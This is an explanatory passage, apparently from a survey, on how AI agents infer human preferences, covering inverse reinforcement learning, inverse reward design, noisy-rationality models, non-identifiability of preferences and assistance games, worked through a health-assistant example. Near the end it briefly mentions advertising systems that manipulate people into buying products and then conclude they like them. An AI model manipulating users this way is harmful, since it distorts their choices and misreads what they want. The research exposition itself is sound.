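The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, because people keep the features they attend to fairly constant. It judges the variation by comparing it with simulations in which the feature did or did not matter. It then names the feature, as in "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop," and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. Similarly, a user's health data might show that she goes to bed at the same time every night but exercises anywhere from zero to five hours a week. The regular bedtime suggests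 that she cares about sleep, but only she can say whether her exercise is irregular because she is indifferent to it or because her job gets in the way.

In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations improved the learned reward function by 0.021 on a normalised scale when the robot named the feature. They made it slightly worse when the robot gave no guidance (−0.018) or only showed its current behaviour (−0.016). The differences were statistically significant but small. The robot's explanation always named the right feature, and the participants knew all four goals in advance, so the study tested only whether naming a gap helps people teach. Merker and colleagues tested whether the robot can find the gap only with simulated people.

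*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes two uses for the gaps a robot finds this way. The robot can correct its belief so that it does not mistake a neglected feature for an unimportant one, and it can direct the person's attention to that feature when asking her to compare two options.

A related technique is to ask why someone prefers one option to another. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, show people two ways of driving a car and ask which they prefer and which feature is most responsible. They assume that the probability of naming feature f depends on its weight and on how much the two options, A and B, differ on it:

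P(f | θ) ∝ exp(β θ_f |Φ_f(A) − Φ_f(B)|)

Endurance training and the sleep programme differ by 6 points on heart risk, 6 on mood and sleep, and 2 on mobility and pain. For the heart-first user, multiplying by her weights gives 4.8, 0.6 and 0.2. With β = 1, the model gives a probability of about 98% that she names heart risk. Basu and colleagues also let people answer "I don't know", which is likely in their model when the features contribute about equally. In simulations, adding the question about features led to more accurate reward functions than comparisons alone, and people in a follow-up study preferred the resulting driving style.

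But the answer had to be one of seven features that the car already used, so a passenger who preferred the first route for any other reason could not have given it.

### Why the unlisted dimension is the hard case

Suppose the health user wants company most, which is not one of the agent's three dimensions. She chooses endurance training because it comes with a running club that two of her friends belong to.

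Suppose the agent expects a user to choose each plan with a probability proportional to e^U, where U is the plan's utility for her type. Given the utilities in the earlier table, a heart-first user would choose endurance training 94% of the time, and users of the other two types would choose it about 1% of the time. If the user chooses endurance training, the agent's probability that she is heart-first rises from 0.5 to 0.99 by Bayes' rule, and the entropy of its belief falls from 1.49 bits to 0.09.

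The agent is now almost certain, but all three of its hypotheses are wrong, and further visits to the running club would only make it more confident. If it asks questions only when it is unsure which hypothesis is right, it will not ask one here. When it finds a solitary treadmill programme that is slightly better for the heart, it will recommend that, and the user will lose what she went to the club for.

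This problem is known as hypothesis-space misspecification, meaning that the truth lies outside the set of possibilities the agent considers. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) explains that even methods that track uncertainty normally use a person's behaviour to work out which hypothesis is correct, without considering whether any of them is correct. A longer list of dimensions makes the problem rarer but cannot rule it out.

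### Noticing that no listed dimension explains the behaviour

Bobu and colleagues' remedy uses the number β, which represents how closely a person's choices follow her wants. If the probability of choosing a plan is proportional to e^(βU), a β of zero means that she chooses at random, and a very high β means that she almost always picks the best plan for her. The running-club calculation fixed β at 1, and fixing it in advance is the usual practice. Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer β together with the weights θ:

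b′(θ, β) ∝ P(behaviour | θ, β) × b(θ, β)

Here b is the robot's belief before it observes the behaviour, and b′ is its belief afterwards. If one set of weights explains the behaviour well, the robot infers a high β for those weights. If the most likely β is low for every set of weights, the robot concludes that it does not understand what the person is doing.

In one example, the robot's model for moving a cup had three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. A perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup near the table led the robot to the right weights and the highest β. A real person's clumsier demonstration of the same behavior led it to the right weights and a moderately high β. A perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from a person's body, which was not one of the three features, left its belief spread over all the weights at the lowest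 values of β.

The health agent could detect its mistake in the same way if the user's friends changed activities. Suppose they move to the sleep programme's group sessions and then to the gentle strength class, and she follows them, so that she has now chosen each plan once. For all three types, the value of β that best fits these choices is zero, so her choices look random to the agent. The agent should then ask what she liked about each plan.

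Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person stop to ask, but they also consider having the robot ignore input it cannot explain. Ignoring such input may be sensible when someone bumps into a robot arm, but it would be a poor policy for a health agent, because choices the agent cannot explain may be its only sign that it has misunderstood the person's goal.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of the method. A person may want something outside the robot's list while her behaviour still fits the list fairly well, and the robot treats the mismatch as slight noise. The first visit to the running club is an even clearer case, since the heart-first hypothesis explains it without any noise. This happens more often when the hypotheses are more flexible, because the robot needs more varied evidence before they all fail. A low β can also come from a bad week or a careless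 click, and it doesn't show which dimension is missing.

To find that out, the agent needs the person to teach it the new feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), she does this with "feature traces", guiding the robot from a position where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak, for instance from directly above the laptop to well away from it. The robot learns a function that falls steadily along each trace. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes how the robot detects that its features are incomplete, asks for traces, learns the missing feature and adjusts the reward function to include it.

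A health agent could ask the user to rank her recent sessions from most to least enjoyable, then look for what changes along the ranking. If she did the top session with five friends and the bottom one alone on a treadmill, company is an obvious candidate. This works only if she can recognise the quality that was missing. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* makes the same assumption, on the grounds that a person who has just corrected a robot knows what she was trying to correct.

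### Noticing features that the goal's author never considered

An agent can check for a poor fit only once there is some behaviour to examine. It can sometimes find a gap in the goal earlier by comparing its present situation with the one its user had in mind when she set it.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward function does not mention lava. When the robot later encounters lava, its reward function, taken literally, gives it no reason to go around.

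Inverse reward design treats the reward function that Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, not as a definition of it. The main assumption is that she is likely to write a given proxy to the extent that it produces good behaviour in the environment she has in mind:

P(proxy | true goal) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is how well the proxy's behaviour in that environment serves the true goal, and β is how skilled the robot assumes Alice is at writing reward functions. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer which goals could have led her to write the proxy. In a world without lava, a goal that penalises lava and a goal that ignores it would lead to the same behaviour, so her proxy gives no reason to favour either one. The robot therefore remains uncertain whether her goal penalises lava, and it avoids lava if it plans for the worst plausible goal.

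Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on small grid maps that had no lava in training and 5% lava in testing. Their robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. It did less well when a classifier first labelled every square as grass, dirt or target. The robot then had to infer a reward function from behaviour planned on those labels instead of on the raw observations, which made it harder to find one that fitted the behaviour and to recognise how uncertain it was.

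Suppose a user asks the agent to get her resting heart rate below 65 and is thinking of exercise. When exercise lowers the rate, the heart has usually become fitter. The agent later gains access to an online medical service and finds that beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart, could bring her rate below 65 within days. When exercise was the only option, she would have made the same request whether she wanted a fitter heart or a lower number by any means. The request is therefore no evidence that she would accept the drug, and the agent should ask her before it requests a prescription.

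A robot that is cautious but asks no questions can miss good outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it avoids lava, and they expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential. The method also fails if the true goal is not close to any that the robot considers possible, which is the problem of hypothesis-space misspecification. The agent also has to know which situations the person had in mind. Alice's robot has a record of its training environment, but a one-line request in a chat window comes with no such record.

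### Asking the person to define the concept

The agent can also ask the user what she means by "healthy". Most people couldn't give a complete definition on the spot, but they can usually comment on examples. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) describes a dialogue system built around this idea and tested with 30 people in two studies. In the first, 21 people defined "respectful" behaviour, and in the second, nine decided what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable accident.

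The first study used a simple game in which four characters each own an orchard, and one of them moves around collecting apples and garbage. The system sorted more than 1,000 recordings of the game into clusters and showed participants one from each, so that they saw a wide range of behaviour. Participants said whether the character had been respectful, and why. The system then used a language model to guess which features they were using and to suggest others, such as whether the character helped to pick up garbage. Participants could revise their answers. The last question was about a recording for which the system's uncertainty was highest. The system then produced a classifier for each participant that labels new behaviour as respectful or not. The dialogue took 16 minutes on average.

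Participants used 12 features in all. One person cared only about whether the character stayed in its own orchard, while three people used seven features each. Only one pair of participants used the same set. Some features depended on the order of events, such as picking up garbage before taking an apple, or entering an orchard only after its owner had intruded. A fixed list of dimensions scored at a single moment would have missed these.

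The personal classifiers matched participants' own later labels with 68% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A version that used only their first explanations reached 59%. The full system had more of each person's answers, so the suggestions and reflection may not account for the whole difference. A neural network trained on everyone's labels together scored 48%, which suggests that people's ideas of respect differed too much to pool. People agreed more about the car accidents, where a pooled network reached 77% accuracy and the dialogue system reached 65%. Asking each person for a definition is therefore most useful when people mean different things by the same word, as they do with "healthier".

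The health agent could describe several imaginary weeks and ask the user which ones she would call healthy. One week might have five solitary runs, and another might have two group classes and a long dinner with friends. If she rejects the first because "I'd never see anyone," she has named a dimension that nobody had listed. Her open comments can reveal such a dimension if one of the examples brings it to mind, whereas a choice among listed features cannot.

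Many participants in Blair and colleagues' study said their definition of respect changed during the exercise, sometimes because of the system's suggestions. The dialogue may therefore have helped form some of the preferences it recorded, which matters most for features a user has no opinion on yet.

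## Inferring preferences from what a person does and says

Most of what an agent learns about a user comes from ordinary behaviour, such as the apps she installs, the sessions she skips and the remarks she makes in passing. To learn from this behaviour, the agent needs a user model, which is an assumption about how a person with given wants would act. It can then apply Bayes' rule:

P(θ | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | θ) × P(θ)

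Here θ is one set of weights the user might have, P(θ) is the probability the agent gave it before observing the behaviour, and P(behaviour | θ) comes from the user model. The update raises the probability of weights under which the behaviour was likely and lowers the probability of the others.

### How much one choice reveals

The usual user model is noisily rational choice, also called Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that people tend to choose what is better for them but sometimes slip, and that they make costly slips less often than cheap ones:

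P(c | θ) = e^(βU(c)) / (e^(βU(c₁)) + … + e^(βU(cₘ)))

The options are c₁ to cₘ, c is the option the person picks, and U is its utility under the weights θ. As before, β is how closely her choices follow what she wants. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives this rule for an agent that assumes only that a person's choices fall short of the best by some average amount. The rule is the distribution that fits this assumption and adds no further information. A larger shortfall means a lower β.

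Suppose the agent sees the health user install a sleep app instead of a running app. For simplicity, suppose also that each type of user values the running app as much as endurance training, and the sleep app as much as the sleep and stress programme. With β = 1, a heart-first user would pick the sleep app with probability e^3.7 / (e^3.7 + e^7.7), or about 0.02. The probability is 0.99 for a mood-first user and 0.83 for a mobility-first user. Multiplying these probabilities by the agent's current belief of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gives 0.009, 0.296 and 0.166. Dividing each product by their sum gives the new belief.

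| Assumed β | Heart-first | Mood-first | Mobility-first | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Endurance training |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.25 | Sleep and stress programme |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.35 | Sleep and stress programme |
| Very large | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Sleep and stress programme |

The user did the same thing in every row, so differences in how much the agent learns come only from the assumed β. With β = 1, the agent almost rules out the heart-first type, while with β = 0.25 it still gives that type more than a one-in-four chance. An agent that sets β too high will treat a careless tap as firm evidence. The last row shows that even a perfectly consistent user would leave the agent uncertain, because mood-first and mobility-first users would both pick the sleep app.

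The agent cannot estimate β from her behaviour alone, because the rule depends only on β multiplied by U. A person who cares intensely but chooses carelessly can act the same as one who cares mildly but chooses carefully. The agent can estimate β only after fixing the scale of utility, as the health example does with scores from 0 to 10 and weights that add up to 1.

### Different kinds of evidence

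Jeon and colleagues show that the same rule covers many kinds of behaviour. The agent first works out which options the person was choosing from, even if nobody listed them. It then links each option to an outcome whose utility it can calculate. For example, someone who switches off a moving robot could have done nothing and let it carry on. The robot can therefore infer that she prefers it to stay where it is.

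| Evidence | Health example | What the user could have done instead |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Her exercise over a month | Spent the month in any other way open to her |
| Comparison | Picking one of two plans | Picked the other plan |
| Correction | Moving a 6 a.m. run to the evening | Made another change, or none |
| State of the world | A calendar with every Sunday evening free | Lived in a way that filled those evenings |
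| Language | "Nothing that hurts my knee" | Said something else |

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), assume that an expert is trying to maximise a weighted sum of known features, the same form as the health user's utility. They had in mind tasks such as driving, where it is hard to write down how the aims trade off. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how self-driving vehicles use inferred rewards in situations the demonstrations did not cover. This is the main advantage of learning a reward function over copying behaviour. If the user swims three times a week to spare her knee and the pool closes, an agent that has only copied her has nothing to suggest, while one that has learned how much her knee matters can suggest cycling.

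A demonstration can rule out many sets of weights at once, because the agent can infer that the person preferred what she did to every alternative she passed over. But the agent has to assume that she knew about those alternatives. If she has never heard of tai chi, for example, the agent can't conclude from her choice of another exercise that she likes tai chi less.

**Comparisons.** A comparison has only two options, and both are known. If the user is perfectly consistent, her choice divides the possible weights into two sets and rules one out. For example, if she prefers the sleep programme to endurance training, then −6w₁ + 6w₂ + 2w₃ > 0, where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are her weights on heart risk, mood and mobility. This means that three times her mood weight plus her mobility weight is greater than three times her heart risk weight.

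Comparisons are the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chat assistants. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, and developers use the choice rule above to fit a reward function that scores the preferred outputs higher. They then train the model to produce outputs that score well, which can also make it less likely to ask questions. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that raters usually judge something narrower than what they want for themselves, such as how well a reply follows an instruction. The trained model may therefore produce what raters consider a good answer about exercise without any information about how much weight this user gives each dimension of the goal.

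A correction is evidence about what a person wants in general, as well as an order to change one action. When someone pushes a robot's arm, the robot can spread the push smoothly over the rest of its movement and treat the result as the path she preferred. Similarly, a user who moves a 6 a.m. run to the evening has told the agent something about every future morning, but the agent can't tell from this whether she wants more sleep or dislikes running in the dark.

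A few words can fill that gap. *QuickLAP* (2025) combines physical corrections with what the person says while making them:

P(θ | correction, words) ∝ P(correction | θ) × P(words | correction, θ) × P(θ)

The first two of the three terms on the right also depend on what the robot was about to do. The correction shows what the person wants changed, and the words help explain why. The second term depends on the correction because a remark such as "too close" has no clear meaning until the robot knows what the person moved it away from.

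Praise and criticism also need careful interpretation. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward or punish a robot based on whether it did better or worse than they expected. A thumbs-down on a good plan may mean only that the user expected a better one.

**The state of the world.** People arrange their surroundings to suit themselves, so a robot can learn something about their preferences before it has seen anyone act. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is spotless, people have probably been avoiding it, and the robot should too. Similarly, three years of free Sunday evenings in a calendar suggest that the user wants to keep them free, but this evidence is weaker because the user may never have had an invitation.

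Jeon and colleagues apply the choice rule to a sentence by averaging the utility of all the behaviour that fits it. Suppose the user says "nothing that hurts my knee", and the agent thinks she might instead have said "something for my heart" or "help me sleep". Her actual sentence fits the sleep programme and the gentle strength programme, the heart request fits only endurance training, and the sleep request fits only the sleep programme. With β = 1 and the original belief, the probability that she is mobility-first rises from 0.20 to 0.74. Part of the rise comes from her not asking for help with sleep, which a mood-first user would have done more often.

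People in real conversation aren't limited to a fixed list of sentences, so *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) keeps a set of possible goals written in ordinary language, with a probability for each. According to *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), in this method a language model plays the user under each goal in turn, and the system uses the resulting probabilities to update its belief. The system also adds and removes goals during the conversation, so it could add "exercise with friends" after a remark about a running club. *Where and What* (2026) applies a similar approach to product recommendations. It treats each utterance as an action the user takes towards a hidden goal, because language models often struggle to separate subtle preferences from the surface of a conversation.

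In such systems, the language model serves as the model of the user. If it simulates every user who puts heart health first as someone who talks about cholesterol, the agent will misread a user with the same priority who talks about her father instead.

### Combining evidence, and getting the options wrong

If each piece of evidence depends only on what the person wants, the agent can combine the evidence by multiplying its probabilities. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative kind of feedback when the robot knew little, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning.

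When the person could have given a different kind of feedback, the multiplication ignores the information in that choice. In another simulation, a robot heads for a goal near lava, and the person can either correct its path or switch it off. If every correction leads through lava, she switches it off, and the robot can be more confident that lava is bad. If a safe correction exists and she uses it, the robot learns that reaching the goal matters to her, because she could have switched it off instead. A robot that took account of which kind of feedback she chose learned more than one that did not, provided that the simulated person was reasonably good at choosing between the two. Likewise, a user who reschedules a session tells the agent something different from one who deletes the whole programme.

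Jeon and colleagues also warn that the agent may be wrong about which options the user had. Suppose the app shop stocks a gentle strength app too, and the agent assumes the user saw it. With β = 1, her choice of the sleep app now moves the agent's belief to (0.03, 0.95, 0.02) instead of (0.02, 0.63, 0.35). A mobility-first user would almost certainly have taken the strength app, so the agent concludes that she isn't one. But if the strength app was on a page she never opened, she didn't reject it, and the agent has wrongly discarded a good hypothesis.

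### Many goals fit the same behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) showed that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, which is the central difficulty in inferring preferences from it. The paper characterises all the reward functions for which an observed way of acting is optimal. These include a reward of zero for everything, since a person who wants nothing does equally well whatever she does. Ng and Russell suggested picking a reward function that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This gives the agent a single answer, but the behaviour is no evidence that it is the right one.

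Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward or adding a constant changes nothing about which outcomes a person prefers. Other differences matter more. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a well-known result for behaviour that unfolds over time. Even perfect knowledge of how an expert acts cannot distinguish a reward function r from any function of this form:

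r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount on future rewards, and Φ can be any bounded function of the state. In effect, r′ adds a bonus for arriving in a state and subtracts it on leaving, so the person has no reason to act differently. But the expected bonus depends on where each action usually leads. If that changes, the best action under r′ can differ from the best action under r.

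An agent can learn more about a person's preferences by watching her in more varied conditions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes, what the agent learns will carry over to new ones, even if it never identifies the reward function completely. For example, if a user lives next door to a gym, her visits may reflect a love of the gym or a dislike of travel. Observing her for a month in another town would help to separate the two, but the agent cannot arrange that.

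A person's beliefs are also unknown to an observer. She may take a supplement every morning because she wrongly thinks it protects her heart. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), which is about predicting what AI systems will do, shows that an agent's behaviour gives only partial information about its model of the world and its rewards. An observer who knows neither the person's beliefs nor her wants can explain why she takes the supplement by assuming different beliefs or different wants.

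### Telling preferences from mistakes

People also make systematic mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work and did not want to lose sleep only to miss the deadline.

The noisily rational model can't account for systematic mistakes like this. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Shah compared its explanation of a repeated mistake to a coin that comes up tails every time the person faces the same situation. That is so unlikely that an agent using the model will usually infer that she wanted the result. More data then makes the agent more confident in the wrong answer, as with the running club. If a heart-first user picks the sleep app five times because it is always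 at the top of the list, the agent's probability that she is heart-first falls from 0.5 to below 0.01, even with β = 0.25.

Shah nevertheless mostly agreed with Filan that noisy rationality is a reasonable default for someone who does not know which biases affect a person's choices. Under this model, the person could take any action but is more likely to take better ones.

An agent cannot learn both a person's preferences and her mistakes from behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all her skill and biases. The agent sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Even if it knew what she would do in every possible situation, it could not determine R, because for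 any reward function there is some planner that would produce the same behaviour.

A user who trains on Tuesdays and skips Thursdays may be perfectly rational and want only to keep that schedule. She may also want nothing and be following a fixed routine. Or she may want to ruin her health but be so consistently bad at getting what she wants that she improves it. This last explanation reverses both parts of the sensible one, in which she wants to be healthy and trains for that reason. Her preferences (R) and the way she acts on them (the planner) are both the opposite, so it predicts the same behaviour in every situation.

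Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this will not work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program. The program for an absurd pair is barely longer than one for the behaviour itself, whereas a realistic pair must also specify the person's biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

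Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture, and it is open to doubt. A realistic pair can be complex even if nothing simpler would generate the same behaviour. If people act on goals through a flawed planner, describing the goals and the planner might be the shortest way to describe what they do. The reversed pair is harder to dismiss because its program needs only a couple of extra minus signs. An agent that favours simplicity therefore has almost no reason to prefer the true pair to the reversed one.

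Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the reversed pair with a poker hand. Alice holds strong cards, Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and think her cards are probably better. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that his hand is better. Her rewards are exact opposites, yet both explain the call. Anyone who knew Alice could find out which is right by watching what she does when she already knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that such an observer is already making many assumptions about how people work. They call these "normative assumptions", and no amount of observation can supply them.

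### How much the agent has to assume

The necessary assumptions may be fairly weak. Shah and colleagues tested this in simulated mazes, where the demonstrators had biases such as short-sightedness, overconfidence or giving in to nearby temptations. They used a neural network to model the demonstrators' planning, inferred each demonstrator's reward function, and measured how well an ideal planner pursuing that function would do for the demonstrator.

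| What the system assumed about the planner | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned, starting close to rational | 86.4% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned, with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

The last row is close to what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Without a starting assumption, the system was better at predicting what demonstrators would do in new mazes. For perfectly rational demonstrators, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, against 64% for the version that started by assuming they were close to rational. But the reward functions it inferred were almost worthless. An agent can therefore predict a user's actions well without knowing what would be good for her.

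The experiments used small mazes and simulated people, and the neural network itself introduced error. For perfectly rational demonstrators, the share was 98% with an exact model of a rational planner and about 87% when the system learned the planner. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for now, agents need a middle ground between learning biases from data and building in the biases psychologists already know.

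Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming instead that people are resource-rational, meaning that they make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. Many apparent biases then follow from this one principle and don't have to be listed separately. The assumption also gives more weight to decisions that people have thought about for longer. The health agent would therefore use a higher β for a programme the user chose after a week's thought than for an app she installed at midnight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claim only that this approach may avoid the problem of the reversed pair, which seems right, since it assumes from the start that people are trying to get what they want.

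A person's bias can help an agent infer her preferences, if the agent knows about the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person would walk away from a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards she preferred, so an agent couldn't infer her preference from her path. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers. Similarly, a user who always overestimates her free time may fill in a training plan she could never keep to, which would show the agent what she would do with more time.

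People also change as they gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that much of the earlier work on biases assumed a person's way of choosing stays fixed, and it studies how to infer preferences from someone who is still learning what is good for her. If a beginner chooses running for a month and then gives it up, the agent should not treat that month as evidence that she likes running.

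Preferences are also harder to infer when the agent influences the person's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann mention advertising systems that manipulate people into buying a product and then conclude that those people like it. If the health agent sends daily reminders about the sleep app, her use of the app partly reflects how well the reminders work.

### Whether preferences are the right thing to learn

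Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question whether preferences are the right thing to infer. In decision theory, a preference only ranks one option above another. It leaves out the person's reasons, and without them an agent will struggle to predict what the person would endorse in a new situation. They give "health" as an example of a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. On their account, people first judge the options by several such concepts, then weigh those judgements against one another where they can, and then decide. This weighing may be incomplete and may give a different result in another context.

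If they are right, an agent that infers a single set of weights from a user's choices has recorded the outcome of her reasoning on particular days, which could mislead it later. Someone who has had a bad knee for ten years may have stopped wanting to hike, so her choices show no interest in it. She might want to hike again if treatment made it possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore argue that a general assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, not simply to satisfy preferences. It would admit its uncertainty, avoid assuming that preferences from one context hold in another, and leave hard choices to the person who has to live with them.

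The methods above still have uses despite this criticism. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one thing for another. They also accept that a good assistant has to learn what each user prefers. Choosing an eight-week exercise plan is close to these narrow tasks, but an assistant that manages someone's health for twenty years would need to know why they made their choices and notice when those reasons no longer apply.

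### What a question can settle

An agent that only watches can learn only from the choices the user happens to face. After the user installs the sleep app, the agent with β = 1 is still unsure whether she is mood-first or mobility-first, and it could wait months for a choice that distinguishes the two. It can offer her such a choice by asking whether she would prefer the sleep programme or the gentle strength programme. If she picks the strength programme, the probability that she is mobility-first rises from 0.35 to 0.91. If she picks the sleep programme, the probability that she is mood-first rises from 0.63 to 0.98.

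The agent can also ask questions to distinguish what a person wants from her mistakes and beliefs. It could ask whether she skipped Thursday's session because she didn't want to go or because she overslept, or what she expects the supplement to do. Her past behaviour may fit different answers equally well.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to the answers, because answering is also behaviour. In principle, a person with a reversed planner would reliably say the opposite of what she wants. The agent can rule this out only by assuming that people usually try to answer truthfully and know roughly what they want. That is easier to defend than assuming that every tap on a screen reflects a preference, but it is not always true. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people judge their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

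## Why an agent that is unsure of the goal has a reason to ask

An agent that can interpret answers may still have no reason to ask questions. If its designer has told it only to minimise heart risk, asking what the user wants takes time and cannot improve its score. The designer could add a rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 80% sure", but the agent would then ask questions whose answers would not affect its actions, and would fail to ask when it was more than 80% sure but a mistake would be serious. An assistance game needs no such rule, because the agent's goal is to maximise the person's own reward function, which it is initially uncertain about. It therefore has a reason to ask whenever the answer is likely to help the person more than the question inconveniences them.

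### The parts of an assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game with two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same reward. Only the human knows the reward function. The definition has eight parts:

| Part | Meaning | Health example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | Her fitness, her knee, her calendar, what the agent has booked |
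| Aᴴ | The person's possible actions | Exercising, cancelling a class, answering a question |
| Aᴿ | The agent's possible actions | Booking a class, asking a question, doing nothing |
| T(s′ given s, aᴴ, aᴿ) | How likely each next state is, given the current state and both actions | How a month of running affects her knee |
| Θ | The possible settings of the reward function, which stay fixed during the game | The three types of user |
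| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | The shared reward, which depends on the true setting θ | How good the month was for her, given her weights |
| P₀(s₀, θ) | The probabilities of each starting state and setting, which both players know | 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three types |
| γ | A discount between 0 and 1 on later rewards | How much next year counts compared with this week |

The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ. Only the person sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions and see what the other did, and then the world moves to its next state. The agent can base its choices only on the states and actions so far, while the person can also use θ. The best pair of strategies has the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

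Sharing a person's reward function is different from copying her desires. A robot that watches someone every morning could infer that she wants coffee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it should then get coffee for her, not start wanting coffee itself. In the game, the robot's objective is her reward from the start, and watching her changes only what it knows about that reward.

### Turning two players into one decision-maker

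General algorithms for cooperation between players who have seen different things take doubly exponential time, because each player has to reason about what the other might know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an assistance game is easier to solve because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't.

The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees what both players can see. At each step, the coordinator gives the agent an action and gives the person a rule that assigns an action to each value of θ, such as "if you are heart-first, go for a run; if you are mood-first, rest". Any pair of player strategies corresponds to a coordinator strategy that earns the same reward. The game therefore becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single decision-maker acts without seeing part of the state. The hidden state combines s and θ, so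 with 100 states of the world and three types of user, there are 300 combinations.

The agent can therefore act optimally knowing only the current state and its own belief about θ. If the health agent has updated its three probabilities correctly, it doesn't need to reread the user's earlier messages.

The result describes the best the two could do if they agreed on their strategies in advance, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that real people will not follow a set strategy. A more practical approach is to assume a fixed model of the user and find the agent's best response to it. This problem is also a POMDP, but the accuracy of the user model limits how well the agent can do.

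### Asking, waiting and teaching

In the health example, an agent that chooses without asking picks endurance training, which has an expected utility of 5.46. If it first asks the user which type she is and she answers correctly, it can choose the best plan for her type, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 7.7 + 0.3 × 7.9 + 0.2 × 8.0 = 7.82. Asking is better as long as the time and annoyance lower her utility by less than 2.36 points. If the agent already knew that she was heart-first, it would get 7.7 with or without the question, so even a little lost time or annoyance would be a reason not to ask.

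Waiting can be worthwhile for the same reason. Suppose the user is about to install either the running app or the sleep app from the earlier example, and the agent again assumes β = 1. If it waits to see her choice and then picks a plan, its expected utility is 6.99, much higher than if it acts now. If a question would lower her utility by at least 0.83 points more than the delay would, waiting is also better than asking.

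The person also has a reason to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a game about office supplies. The person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own work and gains 4.1 from the robot's. In the best pair of strategies, she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). At the lower limit, a total of 92 staples is worth the same to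 her as a total of 51 of each item.

Hadfield-Menell told Filan (2021) that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour, assumes they act as though they don't know the agent is watching. A user who does know may spend her first week on one swim, one yoga class and one early night to show the agent the range of things she likes. An agent that treats this as an ordinary week might wrongly conclude that she wants equal amounts of each.

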